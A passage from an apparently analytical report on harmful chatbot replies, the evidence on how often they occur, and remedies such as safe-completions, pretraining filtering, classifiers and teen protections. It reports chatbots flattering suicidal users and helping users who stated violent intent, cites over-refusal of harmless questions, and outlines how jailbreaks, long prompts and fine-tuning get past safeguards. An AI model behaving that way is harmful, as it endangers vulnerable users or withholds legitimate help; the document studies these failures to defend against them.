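In the Florida State University case, the opposite fault, missing signs of the user's intent, seems to have mattered more. Those signs were in the pattern of the questions, so a model that judged only the danger of each answer would also have missed them. Intent is an unreliable guide to whether a single technical answer is safe, but it may be the only warning in a long conversation about violence.

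### A theorem about rare behaviour

The theorem by Wolf is the most general of the explanations. It treats a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where α is the weight of the bad component P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that every sentence can be scored for a behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The bad component must have a negative average score, γ. It must also be distinguishable from the good one, which means that each further sentence typical of it is, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence, β, that the text came from P₋. Under these assumptions, some prompt will bring the model's average score as close to γ as one likes.

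The reason is that a prompt changes the weights. After a prompt *s*, the odds of the bad component are

(α / (1 − α)) × (P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*)).

If each sentence of the prompt multiplies these odds by about e^β, the two components are equally likely after roughly ln((1 − α)/α) / β sentences. With β = 1, that is about 14 sentences when α is one in a million and about 28 when α is one in a trillion, so safety training that makes the behaviour a million times rarer only doubles the length of prompt needed.

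Wolf extends the result to conversations with short messages, provided the evidence from each sentence does not vary too much. By this account, instructions that a company adds in advance provide only limited protection.

A prompt that exists may still be hard to find, and a filter might block it. The theorem also allows prompts of any length, while real models have a limit. But the proof also constructs such a prompt, by a method that Wolf describes as practical, and such prompts worked on real Llama models. Someone running an open-weight model in private may therefore find one without much difficulty. It is harder for a stranger using a commercial service.

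The theorem's assumptions leave other ways to avoid its conclusion. A developer could try to remove the bad component entirely, although no number of tests can distinguish a probability of zero from one in a billion. The theorem also concerns behaviour, not knowledge, so a model that never learned how to make a weapon might agree to help but give wrong instructions. And because the theorem relies on scores for single sentences, it has little bearing on harmless answers that become dangerous in combination.

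### Which explanation fits which failure

The explanations are compatible, and each suits some of the five routes to harmful output better than others.

| Explanation | Jailbreak | Plain compliance | Long conversations | Fine-tuning and altered open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing goals and gaps in coverage | Yes, with direct tests | Where safety examples missed the subject | Plausible but untested | Partly |
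| First few words | Yes, for some jailbreaks | No | Not by itself | Yes, with the best evidence |
| Intent instead of harm | Yes, if the user makes a request sound innocent | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Wolf's theorem | Yes | No | Only if the user chooses messages for the purpose | No, since it assumes a fixed model |

The Government Accountability Office's tests fit the first row best, because the platforms resisted at first and gave way to a tester who knew how to get around them. The teenagers' questions in *Killer Apps* need a different explanation, because those testers stated violent intentions openly and most of the chatbots still helped. A model that judged intent should have refused. Most likely, the developers had trained or tested their chatbots too little on such conversations.

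When a model simply complies, it may sometimes be doing what it was trained to do. The families of Raine and Nelson allege that OpenAI changed its guidelines so that ChatGPT would keep talking about suicide and stop lecturing users about drugs. If ChatGPT was trained to answer this way, explaining its answers doesn't require a theory of why refusals break.

The four explanations are least useful for the flattery and emotional dependence in the suicide cases. All four try to explain why a model gives a reply its developer wanted it to withhold, but flattery and emotional dependence involve no refusal to get past. The competing-goals explanation fits best, since training a model to please people can conflict with keeping them safe. But Wei and colleagues tested it with requests for forbidden content. Testing it on these cases would mean comparing models rewarded more and less for pleasing users,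 in long conversations with someone in distress.

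## How often it happens: usage data and incident records

Lawsuits, police files and covert tests can't show how often a chatbot gives harmful replies in ordinary use. Measuring that would require counting such replies in real conversations, and the companies hold nearly all of those. OpenAI has published some estimates about suicidal users. A court in New York has also made OpenAI show 20 million ChatGPT conversations to outside experts, who searched them for copied text.

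### How many users write about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also saw possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Some people are in both groups, so the two numbers can't be added.

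The weekly figure of 1.2 million includes people in distress whether or not ChatGPT made their distress worse. It can't be converted into a yearly figure, which could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people write about suicide every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week.

OpenAI uses software to find the warning signs, and rare events are hard to count this way. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would flag 800,000 people a week, two-thirds of the published number, even if none of them were suicidal. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch more real cases. The software also misses people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that its classifier sometimes "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", as it apparently did with the last photograph Adam Raine sent. The true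 number could be well above or below 1.2 million.

The number may also have grown. OpenAI says in a brief filed in September 2026 that over a billion people use its models. The same share of a billion would be 1.5 million people, but the brief does not give the number of users active each week.

### Why a test score can't be multiplied by the number of users

The October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August version. These data do not support multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million to conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week.

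OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Test results can also differ from results in real use. On the test for psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, but OpenAI estimates that failures in real conversations of this kind fell by only 65%. The latest models scored above 95% on a separate set of long conversations. The two sets probably differ in difficulty, so the improvement over the 91% does not show that long conversations are safer.

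The calculation also counts conversations and people as if they were the same. Someone who sends many risky messages has many chances of getting a bad reply, so the share of people affected can be much higher than the failure rate per message.

Not every failure is dangerous, because OpenAI counts any reply that does not fully comply with its desired behaviour as a failure. That could include a clumsy expression of sympathy as well as encouragement of suicide.

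The most useful figure would be the failure rate in real conversations about suicide. OpenAI reports that this rate fell by an estimated 65%, but gives neither the starting rate nor the final one. The drop could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If these were shares of the 1.2 million people, 42,000 of them a week would still get a poor reply in the first case and 420 in the second. OpenAI must have estimated both rates to calculate the drop, so it could presumably publish them. Its 2026 update on sensitive conversations again gave relative gains on hard internal tests.

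### The 20 million conversations in the New York case

The news publishers suing OpenAI originally asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI objected to the cost, and the publishers accepted its offer of 20 million as a first step, according to their joint motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 (Anderson Kill, *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute*, 2025). It contains nothing from OpenAI's service for developers, and the publishers say the company destroyed almost all of that service's logs. The sample is less than 0.05% of the conversations that OpenAI had stored, according to Tobitt's *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* (2025).

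OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to handing over the chats, but lost. The first version it produced, in December 2025, had 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called it "unusable". The publishers received a more readable version in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

The experts found very little copied text. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the news article count of 24, and its brief against the authors gives the book counts. PPC Land reports the remaining figure, which also comes from OpenAI's side.

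| Who searched | What they looked for | Conversations | Copies found | Copies per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million | 24 | 1.2 |
| Experts for both sides | News articles | 108 million | 68 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's expert | Books | 20 million | 14 | 0.7 |
| Authors' side | Books | 108 million | 31 | 0.3 |

Twelve of the 14 passages copied from books had 32 words or fewer, below the usual minimum of about 37 words for showing that a model memorised a text. The other two had 67 and 122 words.

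ChatGPT rarely recites articles or books to consumers, perhaps mainly because they rarely ask. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers themselves had admitted that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with their claims about copied output. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. If all 24 copies were among them, at least 1.2% of the relevant conversations contained one, which is 10,000 times the overall rate. Unlike the overall rate, this figure indicates what happens when someone wants an article, but it is rough because the publishers had not yet seen the sample when OpenAI described their concession.

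A tiny rate can also produce a large total. If 20 million conversations are less than 0.05% of what OpenAI had stored, the full set is more than 40 billion conversations. At 1.2 copies per million conversations, it would contain at least 48,000 copies of the publishers' text.

### What the publishers say is wrong with the sample

The publishers argue that the sample is skewed because OpenAI kept deleting conversations after a court ordered it to preserve them. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected chats because of deletions and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, though their individual figures (5% and about 3.7%) add up to about 8.7%.

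Replacements on that scale could not hide widespread copying unless the missing chats were very unusual. If 2 million chats were missing and contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest, the original sample would have had about 51 copies instead of 24, which is still only 2.5 per million.

Chats that disappeared before anyone drew the sample create a bigger uncertainty. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save. People who use a chatbot to get around a paywall may be more likely to do either, although nobody has shown this.

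The publishers also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. This shortage could hide some copying of news, but it has little bearing on how much the models memorised, because ChatGPT took the text in those replies from the web.

OpenAI's filter against copied text could have hidden memorised passages too. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced the filter. These and the original sample apparently make up the 108 million conversations that the experts searched. The larger collection has a lower rate of copying, so there is no sign that copying was common before the filter. However, the older chats came from earlier models, which may have memorised less, and the experts may have counted copies differently.

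The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and, as a penalty, to find that its logs contain or would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. Their motion was still pending in September 2026. If the court grants it, the record could include a finding of substantial copying even though no one has measured the amount. The publishers also allege that OpenAI had been searching its own logs for copied text since 2023, in a project called Giraffe, while telling the court that it had no suitable tool. The details of what OpenAI found are blacked out in the public version of the motion.

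### What misuse reports leave out

The New York searches covered only copied text, and OpenAI's October figures covered only mental health. Two company reports on misuse also don't count people who asked for drug doses or for help with an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases involving propaganda, hacking, scams and fake job applicants. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) deals mostly with extortion, fraud and malware.

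Outsiders can't check how the companies choose these cases or how many similar ones they miss. Even a complete count of banned accounts would be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that misuse had increased or that the company had become better at finding it. One person can also open several accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

### Why incident databases follow the news

The OECD runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI. It uses "incident" for an event in which AI contributed to harm and "hazard" for one in which it plausibly could have. AI wrote both the summary and the explanation of the label in the monitor's entry on the suit over Sam Nelson's death, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose*. The explanation first calls ChatGPT's role "alleged" but ends by stating that use of the system "directly led to harm (death) of a person".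 The database therefore counts the death as an incident, although no court has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to it.

Incident counts can rise without any change in how chatbots behave. If journalists covered 1% of harmful cases one year and 3% of the same number the next, the total would triple. A law firm that files seven suits in one day can also create a spike. A chart of incidents by date of coverage could even place Nelson's death in the wrong year, because he died in May 2025 and his parents sued a year later.

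An incident database is useful for finding cases and noticing new kinds of harm. It can't provide a failure rate, because it doesn't record how many conversations went well, and it misses any harm that goes unreported.

### Studies of people who use chatbots

Researchers can also survey users, which doesn't require company data. In a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, McBain and colleagues (2025) found that about 13% had used generative AI for mental health advice, and nearly 93% of those users thought it helpful. The lawsuits leave out people who found the advice helpful. But a reply can seem helpful and still be harmful, particularly if it agrees with everything the user writes. Surveys also can't include users who have died.

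Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than other respondents. They asked about AI use and symptoms at the same time, so the study can't show whether heavy use worsens depression or depression leads people to use chatbots more.

An experiment can separate these explanations. Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this comparison was not randomised because participants chose how much to use it. The study had no group without a chatbot and did not measure self-harm. None of the three studies can show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide.

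### What an independent measurement would need

The New York case shows that outside experts can search millions of real conversations with names removed. An independent body could do the same for suicide, drugs and weapons, preferably drawing its own sample before anything is deleted. It would need far fewer conversations than the court did. A random sample of a million weekly users would include about 1,500 with explicit signs of suicidal intent. If ChatGPT had failed 15 of them, the researchers could put the failure rate at roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. They would also have to read some unflagged conversations to estimate how many such users the flagging software had missed. Privacy is a more serious objection here than in a dispute over newspaper articles, so the researchers would probably have to read the conversations on secure computers and take no copies away.

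The researchers would have to define failure before they started. When clinicians graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, graders using a broad category such as "undesirable reply" could not reliably detect a failure rate of 1%. Narrower categories would work better, such as giving information about a method, encouraging suicide, or discouraging someone from telling their family. Counting each category separately would also show which failures better refusals could prevent.

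To learn whether the replies change what people do, researchers would need a comparison group. A company could introduce a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves. Because suicide is rare, detecting a 20% difference in deaths would require following about 3 million people in each group for a year, assuming a rate of 14 per 100,000 people a year, roughly the American rate. A company with 800 million weekly users has enough people, but it would need health records to learn who had died. A smaller trial could measure whether users contacted a crisis line or confided in someone they trusted.

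## What has been tried beyond refusals, and how well it works

The claim that safety training cannot make models safe is easiest to defend if safety training means only teaching a model to refuse. Since 2025, companies and researchers have also trained models to consider the danger of their answers, removed dangerous text before pretraining, put stronger filters around models and changed the products. Several of these measures have clearly reduced harmful output in tests, but each leaves at least one of the five routes open.

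### Training on the harm in the answer

OpenAI has developed an alternative to refusal training called safe-completions. Yuan and colleagues describe three kinds of reply that the method teaches: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without working details when the subject is restricted, and a refusal that offers another option. They tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Both versions answered about 9,000 sensitive prompts taken from real ChatGPT use, and another model graded the answers.

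The new method made the model safer on prompts whose purpose was unclear and left it about as safe on plainly harmless or malicious ones. The model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with crimes, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained on refusals. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. So in the fairest comparison, the method mostly made the model more helpful at a similar level of safety.

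The results on biology are similar. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, and the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. OpenAI's commercial models differed more. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer, graders considered the harm moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 also had a different design and different training data, so the difference can't all be credited to safe-completions.

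The test prompts covered crime, sexual content, hate speech and private information, but not self-harm, so the results provide no direct evidence about the conversations in the suicide lawsuits. The method does take intent into account. If a user states a clear wish to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it would otherwise give. That rule would help with an open threat, but less with a pattern that emerges over months of innocent-looking questions.

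Jailbreaks also remain a problem. OpenAI used safe-completions for the whole GPT-5 family, according to its GPT-5 system card, yet GPT-5-mini complied with 49% of the weapons requests in NBC News's jailbreak test. The model also retains what it learned in pretraining, so someone who can fine-tune it may be able to extract that knowledge.

### Keeping dangerous text out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data is a more thorough approach, since nobody can extract knowledge a model never acquired. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined filtering with rewriting. They scored web pages for harmful content and had a model rewrite many of the worst ones. For example, the model turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The researchers also added examples of refusals and lessons about ethics,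 and tagged harmful passages so that the finished model could avoid producing similar text.

Attacks on the small, 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. The model did as well as before on standard tests of ability but refused somewhat more harmless requests. The improvement is large, but if each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance of success, a person making ten attempts would still have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.916^10 ≈ 0.58). Rewriting a page also keeps much of its original information, so this method changes how a model behaves more than what it knows.

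For *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

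This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive in an open-weight model after its release. But Stephen Casper overstated the result when he said, in the University of Oxford's announcement, that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". An attacker with more text and computing power could keep fine-tuning past the point where the researchers stopped. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a chatbot built on one could recover much of what was filtered out by searching the web, without fine-tuning.

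Later work suggests that researchers can make relearning much slower. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and periodically adjusted the model during pretraining to make the unwanted text less likely. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore that knowledge as with filtering alone. The model had only 1 billion parameters, and stronger suppression made it somewhat worse at predicting other text, although this trade-off improved as models grew.

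Filtering has looked weaker in models that work with genetic sequences instead of language. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge. Perhaps the sequences left in the training data were closely related to the ones removed. If so, a filter's durability depends on how much a model can infer from the remaining data, and a more capable model may infer more.

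Some researchers think removing the knowledge is a mistake. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that a model has to understand hazardous material to refuse precisely, and proposes marking such passages in the training text instead of deleting them. In its experiments, models that retained more accurate knowledge were better at recognizing which requests to refuse. The argument is good when a company hosts the chatbot, since a vaccine researcher might need a detailed answer, but poor when the model's weights are open, because anyone who trains away the refusals also gets the marked knowledge.

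### Could filtering work for books or encouragement of suicide?

Books should be easier to filter than dangerous knowledge, since a developer can search its training data for an exact text. A model can't memorise a book that isn't in that data, so no jailbreak or fine-tuning on other novels will bring it out. Unlike refusals, filtering would also address the Munich court's objection to memorised lyrics.

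Removing complete copies might leave a lot behind, because most of the longest passages that Liu and colleagues recovered also appear in ordinary web text. A developer would also have to remove quotations and unauthorised copies from millions of pages, including those with small changes in the text. The model would then lose whatever it learns from good prose, which is why companies want the books. It would be useful to pretrain two models that differ only in whether the data include a set of novels, then compare their writing and how much of each novel anyone can extract.

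To encourage suicide, a model needs only to agree with someone, express sympathy and write fluently about death, which it can learn from novels, letters and ordinary conversations rather than from any particular fact. Filtering out forums that promote suicide and detailed information about methods might have prevented some of the alleged technical answers in the Raine case, but probably not the harmful emotional advice. Such filtering could also remove medical texts that help people recognise danger. And if the flattery came from post-training, OpenAI could teach it again even after filtering the pretraining data.

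The rewritten pages and moral lessons in Safety Pretraining are more promising here because they aim to change behaviour. But Maini and colleagues tested a small model against harmful requests, so we can't tell from their results whether it would go along with a lonely user's bleakest thoughts over several months.

### Filters around the model

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on filters for weapons questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, an unguarded Claude model gave harmful answers 86% of the time, compared with 4.4% with the filters. The filters wrongly refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary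 requests and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic also invited people to attack the filters. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week, and 339 people had more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them got through all eight stages of the test, one with a single method that worked on all the questions.

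A filter that only four of 339 people fully defeated makes an attack take more skill and time, but anyone who succeeds can share the method with others. The company therefore also has to find new jailbreaks and respond to them quickly. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists offline monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and rapid response alongside the filters.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version that sends only suspicious exchanges to a more thorough check. It used about one-fortieth of the computation needed to check every exchange thoroughly, and refused 0.05% of real traffic. Even at that rate, most blocked requests can be harmless. If one request in 100,000 is for help with a weapon, a filter that catches 95.6% of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest would stop about ten dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones in every million.

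Wrongful refusals also affect some users more than others, because a biologist is far more likely to trigger a biology filter than someone asking for a recipe. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the filters on its Fable 5 model cover cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, so more professions are now affected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic changed course in June after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests made to its most capable model. Users who don't know they have received a worse answer may rely on it, whereas those who see a refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

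Filters can cover long conversations and fine-tuned models, but not an open-weight model on someone else's computer. They also work only on the subjects the developer chose. The Government Accountability Office's bomb and electrical grid scenarios, for example, may have fallen largely outside Anthropic's original filters, which targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even on the chosen subjects, filters don't always work, and Google's performed unevenly in the book tests.

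OpenAI's software repeatedly flagged Adam Raine's messages before his suicide but never ended a conversation, according to his parents' lawyers, so a better classifier alone would have made little difference.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of its most capable new models, known as frontier models, until it could improve its misuse filters. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Pretraining of the company's next model faces a separate delay of at least six weeks, which Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) attributes mainly to work on security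 and alignment.

The announcement supports the critics in one respect, because the company with some of the best published results on filters does not consider its current ones good enough for its next models. But more capable models need better filters, so this doesn't mean the current ones have become worse. If 4% of attempts succeed, the harm may be small when the answers are little better than a search engine's, but the same rate could be unacceptable when the answers would help a beginner through a difficult step.

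In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. A successful jailbreak doesn't refute this view of safety, which depends on how often jailbreaks succeed and what they provide.

While a model is held back, the general public cannot misuse it by any method, and the pause causes no wrong refusals on the models already available. However, Anthropic loses sales, and customers go without the new model's benefits. The pause also does nothing about other companies' models, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

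### Age checks, parental alerts and crisis referrals

After the Raine suit, OpenAI changed ChatGPT as well as the models behind it. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls and said it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. In January 2026 it said it would estimate users' ages from their behaviour and give those who seemed under 18 a more restricted version. ChatGPT for Teens, announced on 18 August 2026, added reminders to take breaks and more alerts for parents. It is a collection of settings and classifiers, so the underlying model may be the same one that adults use.

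The most thorough independent test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, gave ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts and ran the same tests before and after the August launch. It takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, though it says they have no influence over the results.

In the tests reported in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), refusals were one of ChatGPT's stronger points. It generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It was worse at recognising when a teenager needed help, and missed more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought it should have pointed to a crisis service. It also talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person.

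The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The institute infers that the system responds to a history of risky messages, not to how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Both explanations fit the results. A tester could distinguish them by linking a new account, waiting two days and trying again.

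The dispute over age estimation is similar. Testers registered as adults, told ChatGPT repeatedly over many days that they were 13, and never received the teenage version. OpenAI says that it deliberately doesn't rely on a stated age alone and can take up to two weeks to decide, with some extra protection in the meantime. Waiting helps avoid restricting adults by mistake, but it could leave a child in crisis without the full teenage protections for up to two weeks.

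OpenAI also responded to the criticism of crisis referrals by saying that, according to its own data, more hotline information is reaching users under 18. But the number of referrals can rise while ChatGPT continues to miss a quarter of the teenagers who need one, especially if many of the new referrals go to people who don't need them.

The before-and-after design is better than a single test because it can show how responses to the same prompts changed. The institute found that some protections got worse after the launch. But OpenAI could have changed the model at the same time, so the new settings may not be the cause. Testing adult accounts with the same prompts on the same dates would have helped to separate the effect of the settings from that of a model change.

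### OpenAI's new limits on weapons questions

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even in conversations that seem harmless. It will give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks, including about the weapons used and how the attacker got them. It will also be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this happens repeatedly.

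These rules restrict some questions that look innocent on their own, as the questions in the Florida State University case did. Another rule, which limits comparisons of the harm that attacks caused, might have covered the accused gunman's question about news coverage. But he was 20, so the tighter rules for teenagers would not have applied to his questions about guns. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, who was 18, would also have been too old for those rules.

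The rules were due to take effect within weeks, so outsiders had little time to test them by early December. A good test would repeat the *Killer Apps* scenarios on teenage and adult accounts, and add harmless questions about hunting, history and self-defence to see whether the limits block those too.

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter. That is about 15 a week, and OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, so it is still very selective about what it refers. The figure does not show how many of the referrals were justified or how many dangerous users the company missed. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report on violence in early 2027, which would be more useful if it included estimates of both.

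### Which routes remain open

Each remedy works best against different routes, and the evidence for some combinations is thin.

| Remedy | Plain compliance | Long conversations | Jailbreaks | Fine-tuning through a company | Altered open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-completions | Reduced | Not tested in the comparison | Partly open | Open | Open |
| Filtering pretraining data | Closed only for knowledge the model lacks | Same | Same, unless the user supplies the text | Much harder | Much harder, but not closed |
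| Filters around the model | Reduced on chosen subjects | Can help | Much harder on chosen subjects | Can help | Open |
| Age checks, alerts and account suspensions | Reduced for some users | Can help, with mixed results | Little effect | Open | Open |

Combining safeguards should help, but probably by less than multiplying their failure rates would imply. If a jailbreak gets past a model's training 10% of the time and past a filter 5% of the time, it would get past both 0.5% of the time if the two failed independently. But a method that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from the filter. Safeguards of different kinds, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model and using a human reviewer, are less likely to fail together than two classifiers trained on similar examples.

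Harm is hardest to prevent when the model is open-weight and the harmful behaviour needs no special knowledge. Of the remedies tried so far, only changes to training remain once someone has downloaded the model, and filtering the training data mostly limits which facts the model learns. Someone could still alter such a model to flatter and encourage a vulnerable user. A company hosting a chatbot has many more options, so the claim that safety measures can't work is considerably weaker for hosted products.

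### The cost of refusing too much

Lawsuits draw attention to answers that a chatbot should not have given, but harmful refusals rarely leave a record. If a chatbot refuses to explain the signs of an overdose and someone dies, the family may never learn about the question, and would have trouble proving that an answer would have helped. A company that responds only to lawsuits will therefore tend to make its chatbot refuse more than is good for its users.

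Safety training can make models refuse many harmless requests. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues gave models 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6%. GPT-4's lower rate means that safety training doesn't have to cause so many mistaken refusals.

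Mistaken refusals are more serious when someone needs information about suicide. In another 2025 study, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Gemini was the least likely to answer directly and often declined even basic questions about statistics, which a worried parent or a teacher could ask. A refusal with a hotline number is better than nothing, but it may not help someone who wants to know how to talk to a friend about suicide.

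Drug questions pose the same problem, as Sam Nelson's first recorded exchange with ChatGPT illustrates. Safe-completions could in principle give safety information, such as which symptoms require an ambulance, without suggesting a dose. The fixed refusals his parents want would be easier to enforce and check, but they would prevent the model from giving some of that information.

OpenAI knowingly accepts some mistaken refusals under its new limits for teenagers. A 16-year-old who hunts with her family may get a worse answer about handling a gun safely. She can probably find that information elsewhere, so the limits may do her little harm. But a teenager planning an attack can often find the information elsewhere too, which makes the limits less useful. They are easiest to justify for questions where a chatbot gives help that a search would not, such as advice tailored to a particular plan.

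Keeping teenagers off ChatGPT until it improves, as Common Sense Media recommends, would have a bigger drawback. OpenAI says in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. The company has a commercial interest in arguing for teenagers' access, and the figure does not show that they learn more with ChatGPT than they would without it. Still, a ban would take those uses away from all teenagers to protect a much smaller number, some of whom would move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

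Developers could use one test to measure both harmful answers and unhelpful refusals. Clinicians would write pairs of similar questions about drugs and suicide, one that deserves a full answer and one that doesn't, and graders would count each kind of mistake separately. A safeguard that halves harmful answers while doubling unhelpful refusals might still be worthwhile for questions about weapons, but it could easily do more harm than good when someone asks whether a friend has taken too much of a drug.
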